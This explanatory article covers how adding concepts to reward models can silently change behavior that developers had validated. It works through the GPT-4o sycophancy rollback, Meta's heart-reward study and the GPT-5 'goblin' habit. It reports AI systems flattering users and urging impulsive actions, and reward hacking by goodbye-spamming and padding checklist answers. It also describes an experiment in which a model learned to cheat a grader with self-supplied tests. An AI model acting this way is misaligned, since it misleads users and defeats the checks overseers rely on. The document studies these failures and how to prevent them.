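# Preserving earlier learned behavior when new concepts are added to a reward model

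## What it means to add a concept to a reward model

A reward model scores the outputs of another model, such as a chatbot or an image generator. Developers use the scores to train that model or to select among its outputs, because qualities like honesty or tact are hard to write down as rules and easier to judge by example. Developers usually add concepts to a reward model over time, as products change and complaints come in. A concept is any quality that the reward should track, such as honesty, harmlessness, brevity or image quality.

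Adding a concept to a reward model can change validated behavior, which is behavior that the developers tested and accepted before the update. A change is silent if it does not show up in their tests of the update. How easily a silent change occurs depends on how the reward model works and where the new concept enters.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Wu's (2025) survey *Sailing by the Stars* uses "reward model" to mean anything that evaluates an output and returns a signal about its quality. The classic kind is a language model with a reward head, a final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single score. Other reward models write a critique.

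The training data for the single-number kind are preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It puts the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another at σ(difference of their scores), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimizes, on average over all pairs,

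loss = −log σ(score of better answer − score of worse answer).

Suppose the better answer scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.0. The difference, called the margin, is 1.0, σ(1.0) is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. A margin of 3.0 would reduce the loss to 0.05. If the two scores were swapped, the margin would be −1.0 and the loss 1.31, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the strongest effect on training. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. This makes raw scores from before and after an update hard to compare, but rankings can still be compared easily.

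The policy is the model that produces the answers and learns to score well on the reward model. In reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs.) The usual objective is the expected score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) got poor results with β at 0 and at 2, and the best results at around 0.01 to 0.02. However, the penalty restrains every kind of drift and contains no information about which behavior someone has validated.

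### Four ways to add a concept

Developers can add a concept without changing the existing reward model by building a second scorer for it and training the policy on a weighted sum of the two scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training in roughly these terms, with several reward signals whose relative weights shape the resulting behavior. In an invented example, the old reward model gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new signal for user approval gives them 0.2 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on the old model and 0.2 on the new signal, the candid answer wins, 0.84 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins, 0.72 to 0.68. The old reward model still ranks the candid answer first, so testing that model alone would not reveal the change.

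**New preference data.** Developers collect pairs that illustrate the concept and train the reward model on them, either continuing from its current weights or starting over with old and new pairs together. This changes the reward model itself, and may change its scores on inputs that have little to do with the new pairs. For example, the makers of several recent reward models curated their data to remove a known preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. They measured how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, first with a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and then with a verbose version of it (477 words). An older model did better with the verbose version. In several newer ones, the correction for length had also affected judgments of correctness.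 They did worse with the verbose version, to the point of preferring concise wrong answers to verbose right ones.

One way to add a concept is to edit the trained weights, which needs no retraining. Fein and colleagues average the internal representations of verbose answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and treat the difference as the direction that encodes length. They then remove that direction from each representation before it reaches the reward head. If the head is linear, this gives the same scores as changing the head's weights. The edit affects every answer the model scores, including any where the direction encodes something besides length.

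When a language model acts as the judge, a developer can add a concept by writing another criterion into its rubric. This changes no weights, but it often changes the verdicts on the old criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), from Peking University and Tencent, tested models as judges of answers from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, giving them either one criterion per call or the whole list (up to ten criteria) at once. With Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the two methods agreed on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. Random variation does not explain this, since repeated runs agreed with each other at least 98% of the time. The 36% figure is low partly because one changed verdict is enough to count a whole conversation as a disagreement. Agreement on individual criteria was 88.7%, so about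 one verdict in nine changed. The effect grew with longer lists. On a set of scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, the same model's scores shifted by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Judging each criterion in its own call avoids the interference but requires many more calls.

Changing a rubric criterion can also fail to change the verdict. In an experiment from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers took 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed the meaning of the criterion while keeping the conversation and answer the same. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did in the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% in those with LLaMA. A developer who edits a rubric may therefore disturb criteria they didn't touch and fail to change the one they meant to change. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports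 a further problem with total scores. A flat weighted sum treats the criteria as independent, so it gives credit for one criterion even when the answer has failed another on which it depends.

### Two levels at which to validate

After any of these additions, a developer can check earlier behavior in the reward model's rankings of held-out pairs, which were not used in training, or in the behavior of a policy trained on the updated reward. The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call good performance by the trained policy the ultimate test of a reward model. They also call this test prohibitively expensive, since each candidate reward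 model requires training a new language model. This expense is an obvious reason to check only the rankings.

A ranking test ignores margins, which is one reason rankings can look fine while the policy changes. A reward model that scores two answers 0.51 and 0.50 passes just as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 does. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of the scores over answers that the policy is likely to give. It proves that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as this variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls to a thousandth, the lower bound on training time becomes ten times as long. A reward model with perfect rankings can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly. Developers normally rescale scores, which corrects a uniform shrinkage. Rescaling does not help if new training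 narrows the margins on honesty pairs and leaves the others wide. No ranking flips, so the test detects no change, but honesty now counts for less whenever it competes with something else.

A second reason is that benchmarks use fixed answers, while a policy in training writes its own. Malik and colleagues trained policies from a single starting model with 17 different reward models. Reward models that scored high on the benchmark often failed to improve the policy when they came from a different model lineage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ran 13 reward models against four language models, using a separate reward model as a stand-in for the truth. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the policy's real gain was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, had already found that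 reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. All of these experiments compare separate reward models rather than one model before and after an update, so they show that benchmark accuracy and policy quality can diverge, but not how often an ordinary update causes this.

The reverse also happens, when a reward model's rankings change but the policy trained on it still looks fine. Malik and colleagues got similarly good policies from reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, as long as the reward model suited the policy. Shang and colleagues partly explain this by proving, in a simplified mathematical setting, that wrong scores barely affect training if they fall on answers the policy almost never gives. The guarantee holds only if the initial probability of those answers is below a limit that depends on the policy and shrinks exponentially with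 the length of training. A developer who tests only the policy could approve a reward model with damaged rankings and discover the damage later, when a longer run or a new policy makes those answers common.

How well a policy appears to perform also depends on which reward model scores it. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a paper on balancing several rewards, reports that policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave those refusals high scores, so evaluating with it would have made the policies look successful. A held-out reward model gave the refusals low scores.

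### Forgetting and negative flips

Retraining a reward model to add a concept disturbs its old judgments because the same weights score many inputs, so an update for one input changes the scores of others. For example, a reward head might have two inputs, accuracy with a weight of 1.0 and warmth with a weight of 0.2. In an old pair, the better answer has 0.5 more accuracy and 1.0 less warmth than the worse one, so its margin is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the ranking is correct. The model is then trained on a new pair in which the better answer has 1.0 more warmth and the same accuracy. One step on the Bradley-Terry loss, with a step size of 1, raises the warmth weight by 1 − σ(0.2) = 0.45, to 0.65. The old margin falls to 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15, which reverses the old ranking even though the update did not use the old pair. If the two pairs had differed in unrelated features, the old margin would not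 have changed.

Catastrophic forgetting is the drastic loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on addition facts involving 1, then on those involving 2. After a single round of training on the second set, it could no longer answer the first set properly. They concluded that interference was catastrophic when a network learned old and new material in sequence, but not when it learned both together.

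A collapse on that scale is hard to miss, but averages can hide smaller losses. To find those, it is useful to count negative flips, which are test items that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all tested items that are negative flips. An item is a preference pair for a reward model and a prompt with a known right response for a policy. In the following made-up update, accuracy rises from 80% to 82%.

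| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 74% | 6% (negative flips) | 80% |
| **Old version wrong** | 8% (positive flips) | 12% | 20% |
| **Total** | 82% | 18% | 100% |

A developer who looks only at the totals sees a gain of two points on a 1,000-item test, but 60 items that used to work no longer do. If most of those items concern one topic, the product is worse for users who care about that topic.

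Updating a model can introduce negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) found them in language-model updates within single model families, and found more of them when the overall gain was small. Retraining on old and new data together does not fully prevent them. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high negative flip rate for classifiers retrained this way.

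However, developers should not aim for a rate of zero in a reward model, because a new concept that changes no rankings is of no use for ranking. If they add brevity, some long answers that used to win should now lose, and a test with the old labels will count each of those reversals as a negative flip. The changes should be limited to the pairs that the developers intended to affect. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) offers a workable version of this aim for a model that learns to decline unanswerable questions, which is to raise the rate of correct abstentions while keeping the loss of originally correct answers under a limit. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to improve the rankings that the new concept should decide while capping negative flips among the other pairs. Developers have to sort the pairs into these two groups before the update,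 because afterwards it is easy to explain any changed ranking as intended.

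## OpenAI adds user ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. According to OpenAI's May 2 account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

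The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

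OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish the weights of the signals or an ablation, in which the model would be retrained with one change left out at a time to see which changes mattered. The evidence for the causal explanation is therefore mostly the company's own account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a similar but simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. It is also unclear how new the ratings were. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as a normal part of how it shapes its models, while its May 2 account says the update added a reward signal based on them. Both can be true if OpenAI had used the ratings before in some other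 way.

### Why the checks did not stop the launch

OpenAI ran offline evaluations, safety evaluations, hands-on tests by experts and an A/B test. In the A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with everyone else's.

The offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to test math, coding, chat performance and personality. Their results generally looked good, including those on behavior. But no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, discourages it. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

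This gap also means that GPT-4o's earlier restraint had not been strictly validated. OpenAI wanted it, and the primary reward signal apparently produced it, but the launch process had no earlier measurement to compare with the new version.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious use and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health, rather than ordinary cases such as flattering a user who asks for an opinion on a business plan. OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a release.

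OpenAI says that some of the experts found the model's behavior slightly off, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests and some testers were more worried about tone and style. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. They say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the candidate, known internally as HH, was too eager to validate users, and opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI knew that its experts had reservations and launched the model anyway.

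OpenAI did so because users in the A/B test preferred HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The test was therefore poor evidence about sycophancy, because it measured roughly what the new reward signal had trained the model to increase. One would expect higher approval whether the answers had improved or had only become more flattering.

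### How an added reward term changes the policy

The usual training objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, determines how much an added signal changes the policy. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, π_ref(y) the probability under the starting (or reference) model, and r(y) the reward. Training then maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

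Now define a candidate policy

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimal policy. Dividing its probabilities for two answers a and b removes Z:

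π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

If a developer adds a signal s to the reward, these odds are multiplied by exp((s(a) − s(b))/β).

Suppose the old reward scores an honest answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, β is 0.5, and the reference model gives the two answers equally often. The odds of flattery are then exp(−2), or 0.135, so the policy flatters about 12% of the time. Adding a new signal that scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher than the honest one multiplies these odds by exp(1.2), or 3.3, and the flattering share rises to 31%. The combined reward still scores the honest answer 0.4 higher, so it would pass a ranking test.

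The same arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless alone can add up. Split the 0.6 into three changes worth 0.2 each. Any one of them raises the flattering share from 12% to 17%, which a launch rule with a tolerance of five points would accept. All three together raise it by 19 points. (Memory and fresher data are not reward terms, so this illustrates OpenAI's diagnosis without confirming it.)

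How much a ranking test misses depends on β. With β at 0.1, the flattering share in the example rises only from 0.005% to 1.8%, because a weakly restrained policy almost always gives the top-scoring answer. But on a prompt where the honest answer originally led by 0.5 instead of 1.0, the new signal reverses the ranking, and the flattering share rises from 0.7% to 73%. A ranking test would catch this reversal if the test set included such a prompt.

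The effect of training also depends on the reference model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that training makes a behavior more common than in the reference model exactly when the behavior has a positive covariance with exp(r/β) among the reference model's answers. If each answer either shows the behavior or doesn't, the size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is how often the reference model shows it. If the reference model in the example flattered 1% of the time instead of half the time, the new signal would raise the trained policy's rate of flattery from 0.14% to 0.45%.

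These formulas describe an ideal optimum that real training only approaches, and OpenAI has not published the objective it used. Still, experiments support the direction of the effect. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers per prompt from a language model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others. So even without a signal from user ratings, an ordinary reward model may reduce sycophancy on most prompts and increase it on a large minority.

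They also derive a remedy, the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from making the policy more sycophantic than the reference model. It would not have prevented the change in the worked example, because the reference model there flatters half the time, so a policy that flatters 31% of the time needs no penalty. Holding the rate at the earlier 12% would require a penalty of 0.6 on the flattering answer, which cancels the new signal for that pair. A developer who wants to preserve earlier behavior would therefore need to set the limit at the previous policy's rate. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Removing the bias directly from the reward model is also difficult, because the kind of linear edit that works for length does not work well for sycophancy.

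### A comparison of weights at Meta

Meta has published a comparison of the kind missing for GPT-4o. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on an answer. Users do this for about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight of this signal (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

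| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and the policy learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes did so turn after turn. The researchers classed this as visible reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. They did not see this repetition at the middle weight and thought that version struck a healthy balance. Yet its rate of "bye" had nearly tripled, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Someone who only read sample conversations could easily have missed both changes.

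If the A/B test had been judged on hearts alone, the most aggressive version would have won. The new reward model also predicted the results of such tests well, since its average score across ten earlier model versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using it to screen releases, but only together with separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, because it mainly captures a positive tone.

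Unlike in the worked example, each reward model at Meta scored its own set of prompts, so no answer received conflicting scores. Helpfulness still fell, which the researchers attribute to the objectives sharing a limited training budget.

### Dilution in rubric rewards

Adding criteria to a rubric reward can reduce the influence of the old criteria, even when the new ones are unrelated to them. The reward is usually the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. With ten equal criteria, each is worth 10% of the reward. If a developer adds two more of the same weight, each is worth one twelfth, or 8.3%. If one answer meets one more of the old criteria than another, and both do equally well on the new ones, its lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.083. When β is 0.05 and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the worse answer's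 share rises from 12% to 16%.

Rescaling the scores would undo this shrinkage, but not the competition between criteria. The worse answer can now make up for the old criterion it misses by meeting one new criterion, and it scores higher if it meets both new criteria while the better answer meets neither. OpenAI's remark that the primary signal lost influence could describe either the shrinkage or the competition.

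How hard a criterion is affects whether a policy ends up satisfying it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions with a standard weighted sum of criteria. Coverage, the score on detailed checklists like those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the entire prompt was "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

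A reminder to drink water can earn as much reward as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and it is far easier to produce. The researchers saw this incentive before any training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they paraphrased an answer.

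They also tried several changes to the reward:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight, some minor ones removed | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups that count only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |
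| Weighted sum plus one criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |

Giving the important criteria more weight to counter dilution had no effect here. Grouping the criteria helped because a policy could no longer use easy points to make up for missing the hard criterion in the same group. Grouping still recovered only about a third of the loss, because the group scores are added together, so a high score in one group can offset a low score in another.

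The last row is the closest to adding a concept to an existing rubric, and the result is encouraging. The extra criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Under the study's weighting rule, it made up between a sixth and a third of the total reward, so it diluted every old criterion at least as much as the two added criteria do in the example with twelve. Yet coverage did not fall when scored by the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and fell by only 1.8 points when scored by a second judge. Dilution alone may therefore do little damage if easy additions cannot satisfy the new criterion.

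All these scores come from language models acting as judges. On a separate set of answers labeled by physicians, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians nearly as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65). Training on a weighted sum did not have the same effect in every subject. In creative and practical writing, it made the answers more appropriate, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish why.

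### What OpenAI changed afterwards

The rollback did not fully undo the problem. OpenAI had described the restored version as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, a late March update called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said publicly that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because reverting further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. A test that compares each new version with the previous one would have treated GG's level of flattery as the accepted standard for HH.

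In the May 2 account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not commit in either document to dropping thumbs ratings as a reward.

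OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, describes a later step against sycophancy itself, a new reward signal that scores how sycophantic an answer is. On an offline test where lower is better, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 and the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B results are more persuasive because they come from a random sample of real conversations. The offline gain is harder to interpret because OpenAI does not say whether the test scored answers the same way as the training reward.

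The remedy was another addition to the reward, so it could have side effects too. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. The card also reports that the main chat model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech, but too much changed between the two models to trace this to any one signal. OpenAI's promise to treat personality as a launch issue did not prevent later problems. For example, the effects of a reward for a "Nerdy" personality spread beyond that setting.

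OpenAI has since widened its published tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced a test set for emotional reliance, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant* card still reported on that behavior. *GPT-5.6*, the card for the August 2026 update of ChatGPT, covers mental health and emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't follow the measure from one version to the next.

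That card also describes a decision much like the one in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were acceptable, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI launched it anyway because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable answers. Unlike in 2025, the online experiments measured the harmful behavior rather than what users liked, and OpenAI disclosed the conflicting results on launch day. It had not yet explained why the results conflicted, and said it would keep investigating after release.

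## A personality reward that spread beyond its setting, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

From November 2025 to April 2026, successive OpenAI models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, mostly as metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose in ChatGPT. This choice added a system prompt that asked for a nerdy, playful and wise mentor, and in training a separate reward encouraged that style. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature mentions also became more common in answers without it. Unlike in the GPT-4o incident, the new reward never scored the ordinary answers that changed.

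### How OpenAI found the cause

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming and did not investigate again until after a larger increase with GPT-5.4. It would presumably have responded faster to a similar rise in medical errors, so the delay is weak evidence about how long a harmful change would last.

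The second investigation started with ChatGPT's traffic. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy as elsewhere. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. But the word had also become more common from release to release, so OpenAI suspected the training.

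OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it consistently gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

Comparing outputs for the same task matters because answers to some tasks both mention goblins more often and score higher. Suppose a reward does not depend on whether an answer mentions goblins, and gives answers about a fantasy game 0.8 and answers about taxes 0.4. If 60% of the game answers and 5% of the tax answers mention goblins, and there are equally many of each, answers that mention goblins average 0.77 and the rest average 0.52, even though the difference within each task is zero.

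The Nerdy reward gave creature words an advantage in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. OpenAI does not report the size of the advantage or the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with creature words favored in 16. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more of 21 would favor creature words about 1.3% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence for a single reward signal, but if OpenAI checked ten signals, the chance that at least one would match that result by luck is about one in eight. The audit is more convincing than this calculation alone implies, because the signal that stood out was for the same personality that the traffic data had pointed to.

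Even a matched comparison does not show whether the reward favored the word itself or the playful style around it. Developers could test this by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in an otherwise identical answer and scoring both versions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses similar training pairs that differ mainly in one attribute, and warns that an edit can inadvertently change other features. That risk is small when only one word changes. OpenAI does not report trying such edits. The distinction matters for the repair because a reward for whimsy in general could produce new tics after developers filter out "goblin". OpenAI found that the model's other tic words included "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

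### Why the habit appeared without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI tested whether the habit was spreading by tracking creature mentions during training, in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 1% to 5%, the rate without it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.1%. The second increase is 50 times smaller in absolute terms, so it is much easier to overlook.

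A real policy, like a reward model, shares its weights across inputs, so training it to say "goblin" after the Nerdy prompt can make the word more likely after other prompts. The formula for the ideal policy, used above for GPT-4o, doesn't predict this spread. It applies to each prompt separately, so the odds change only where the reward is present. If training instead multiplied the odds of a rare word by the same factor after every prompt, the policy would not have learned to limit the word to the Nerdy prompt, and the rates with and without that prompt would rise in parallel, as OpenAI observed.

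However, something else in training, such as another reward or goblin-heavy data, could also have raised both rates in parallel. An ablation without the Nerdy reward could rule this out, but OpenAI reports none. It concludes only that the evidence as a whole suggests transfer from the Nerdy training.

Controlled experiments confirm that this kind of transfer happens and depends on the prompt used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, to teach two small open-weight models to mention goblins. Every example in a given run had the same system prompt. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant," Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under the same prompt and 39% under others. With three other training prompts, the habit barely spread, averaging 63.8% under the training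 prompt and 0.4% under others.

One of the prompts they tested was the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The habit again stayed mostly within the prompt used in training, with a goblin rate 61.9 percentage points higher there than elsewhere. This seems to count against OpenAI's explanation, but the model's earlier training also matters. When the researchers first taught the habit without a system prompt and then trained it again under the three other prompts, the rate elsewhere rose from 46.4% after the first stage to 68.0% after the second. So training under a narrow prompt did increase the habit elsewhere once the model already had it by default. ChatGPT may have been in a similar state by GPT-5.4, because it had been overusing "goblin" since at least GPT-5.1. The comparison is loose, because every training example in the experiment mentioned a goblin.

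Zhao and colleagues also tested transfer in reinforcement learning, which is closer to OpenAI's case. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader that accepted answers that supplied their own meaningless test. All training used one prompt, which described an expert Python programmer. The model never cheated this way before training. Afterwards, it cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to.

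They were able to prevent this with a KL penalty calculated only on answers without a system prompt. The penalty discourages changes to the model's default behavior and places no direct limit on its behavior under the programmer prompt. Cheating fell to at most 0.2% under all four prompts they tested. Accuracy under the programmer prompt reached 44.2%, compared with 38.0% before training and 45.4% without the penalty. An ordinary KL penalty of the same weight also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. (The test set had just 150 problems, so the differences in accuracy are uncertain.)

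In this experiment the penalty removed the behavior even under the training prompt, which would be unwelcome if users had chosen that behavior as a personality. In the goblin experiment, however, a similar penalty reduced mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. A developer who adds a reward for one personality could use such a penalty to protect default behavior without guessing which habit might spread.

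### The loop through reused outputs

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop between generations of models. The Nerdy reward gives higher scores to playful answers, some of which mention creatures, so the policy writes about creatures more often during reinforcement learning. Some of its outputs then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them also learns to mention creatures. If that model then goes through reinforcement learning, it produces more answers with creatures for the reward to reinforce.

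A model trained to imitate a random sample of its own answers should mention goblins about as often as before. The rate rises if developers select high-scoring answers, or if they use answers written under the Nerdy prompt as examples for ordinary conversations. Suppose ordinary answers mention goblins 0.1% of the time and Nerdy answers 10%. If Nerdy answers make up 5% of the examples and the developers leave out the prompt, the next model mentions goblins in about 0.6% of ordinary answers, six times the old rate. OpenAI has not explained how it chose the outputs or whether it kept their prompts.

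The usual KL penalty also doesn't prevent this loop, because it limits change from the starting model, which already has the habit after one round. In the ideal formula, a reward advantage of 0.1 with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of a goblin mention by 2.7, close to the 175% rise that OpenAI measured after GPT-5.1. If each generation's outputs set the starting rate for the next, a rate of 0.1% grows to 0.27%, then 0.74%, then 2.0%, although no generation moves far from its own starting point.

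This helps explain why GPT-5.5 had the habit even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped, as expected, since Nerdy had accounted for two-thirds of the goblin mentions. But retiring a personality only removes a prompt from the product. It doesn't change the model's weights or the next model's training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The model mentioned creatures even more often than GPT-5.4.

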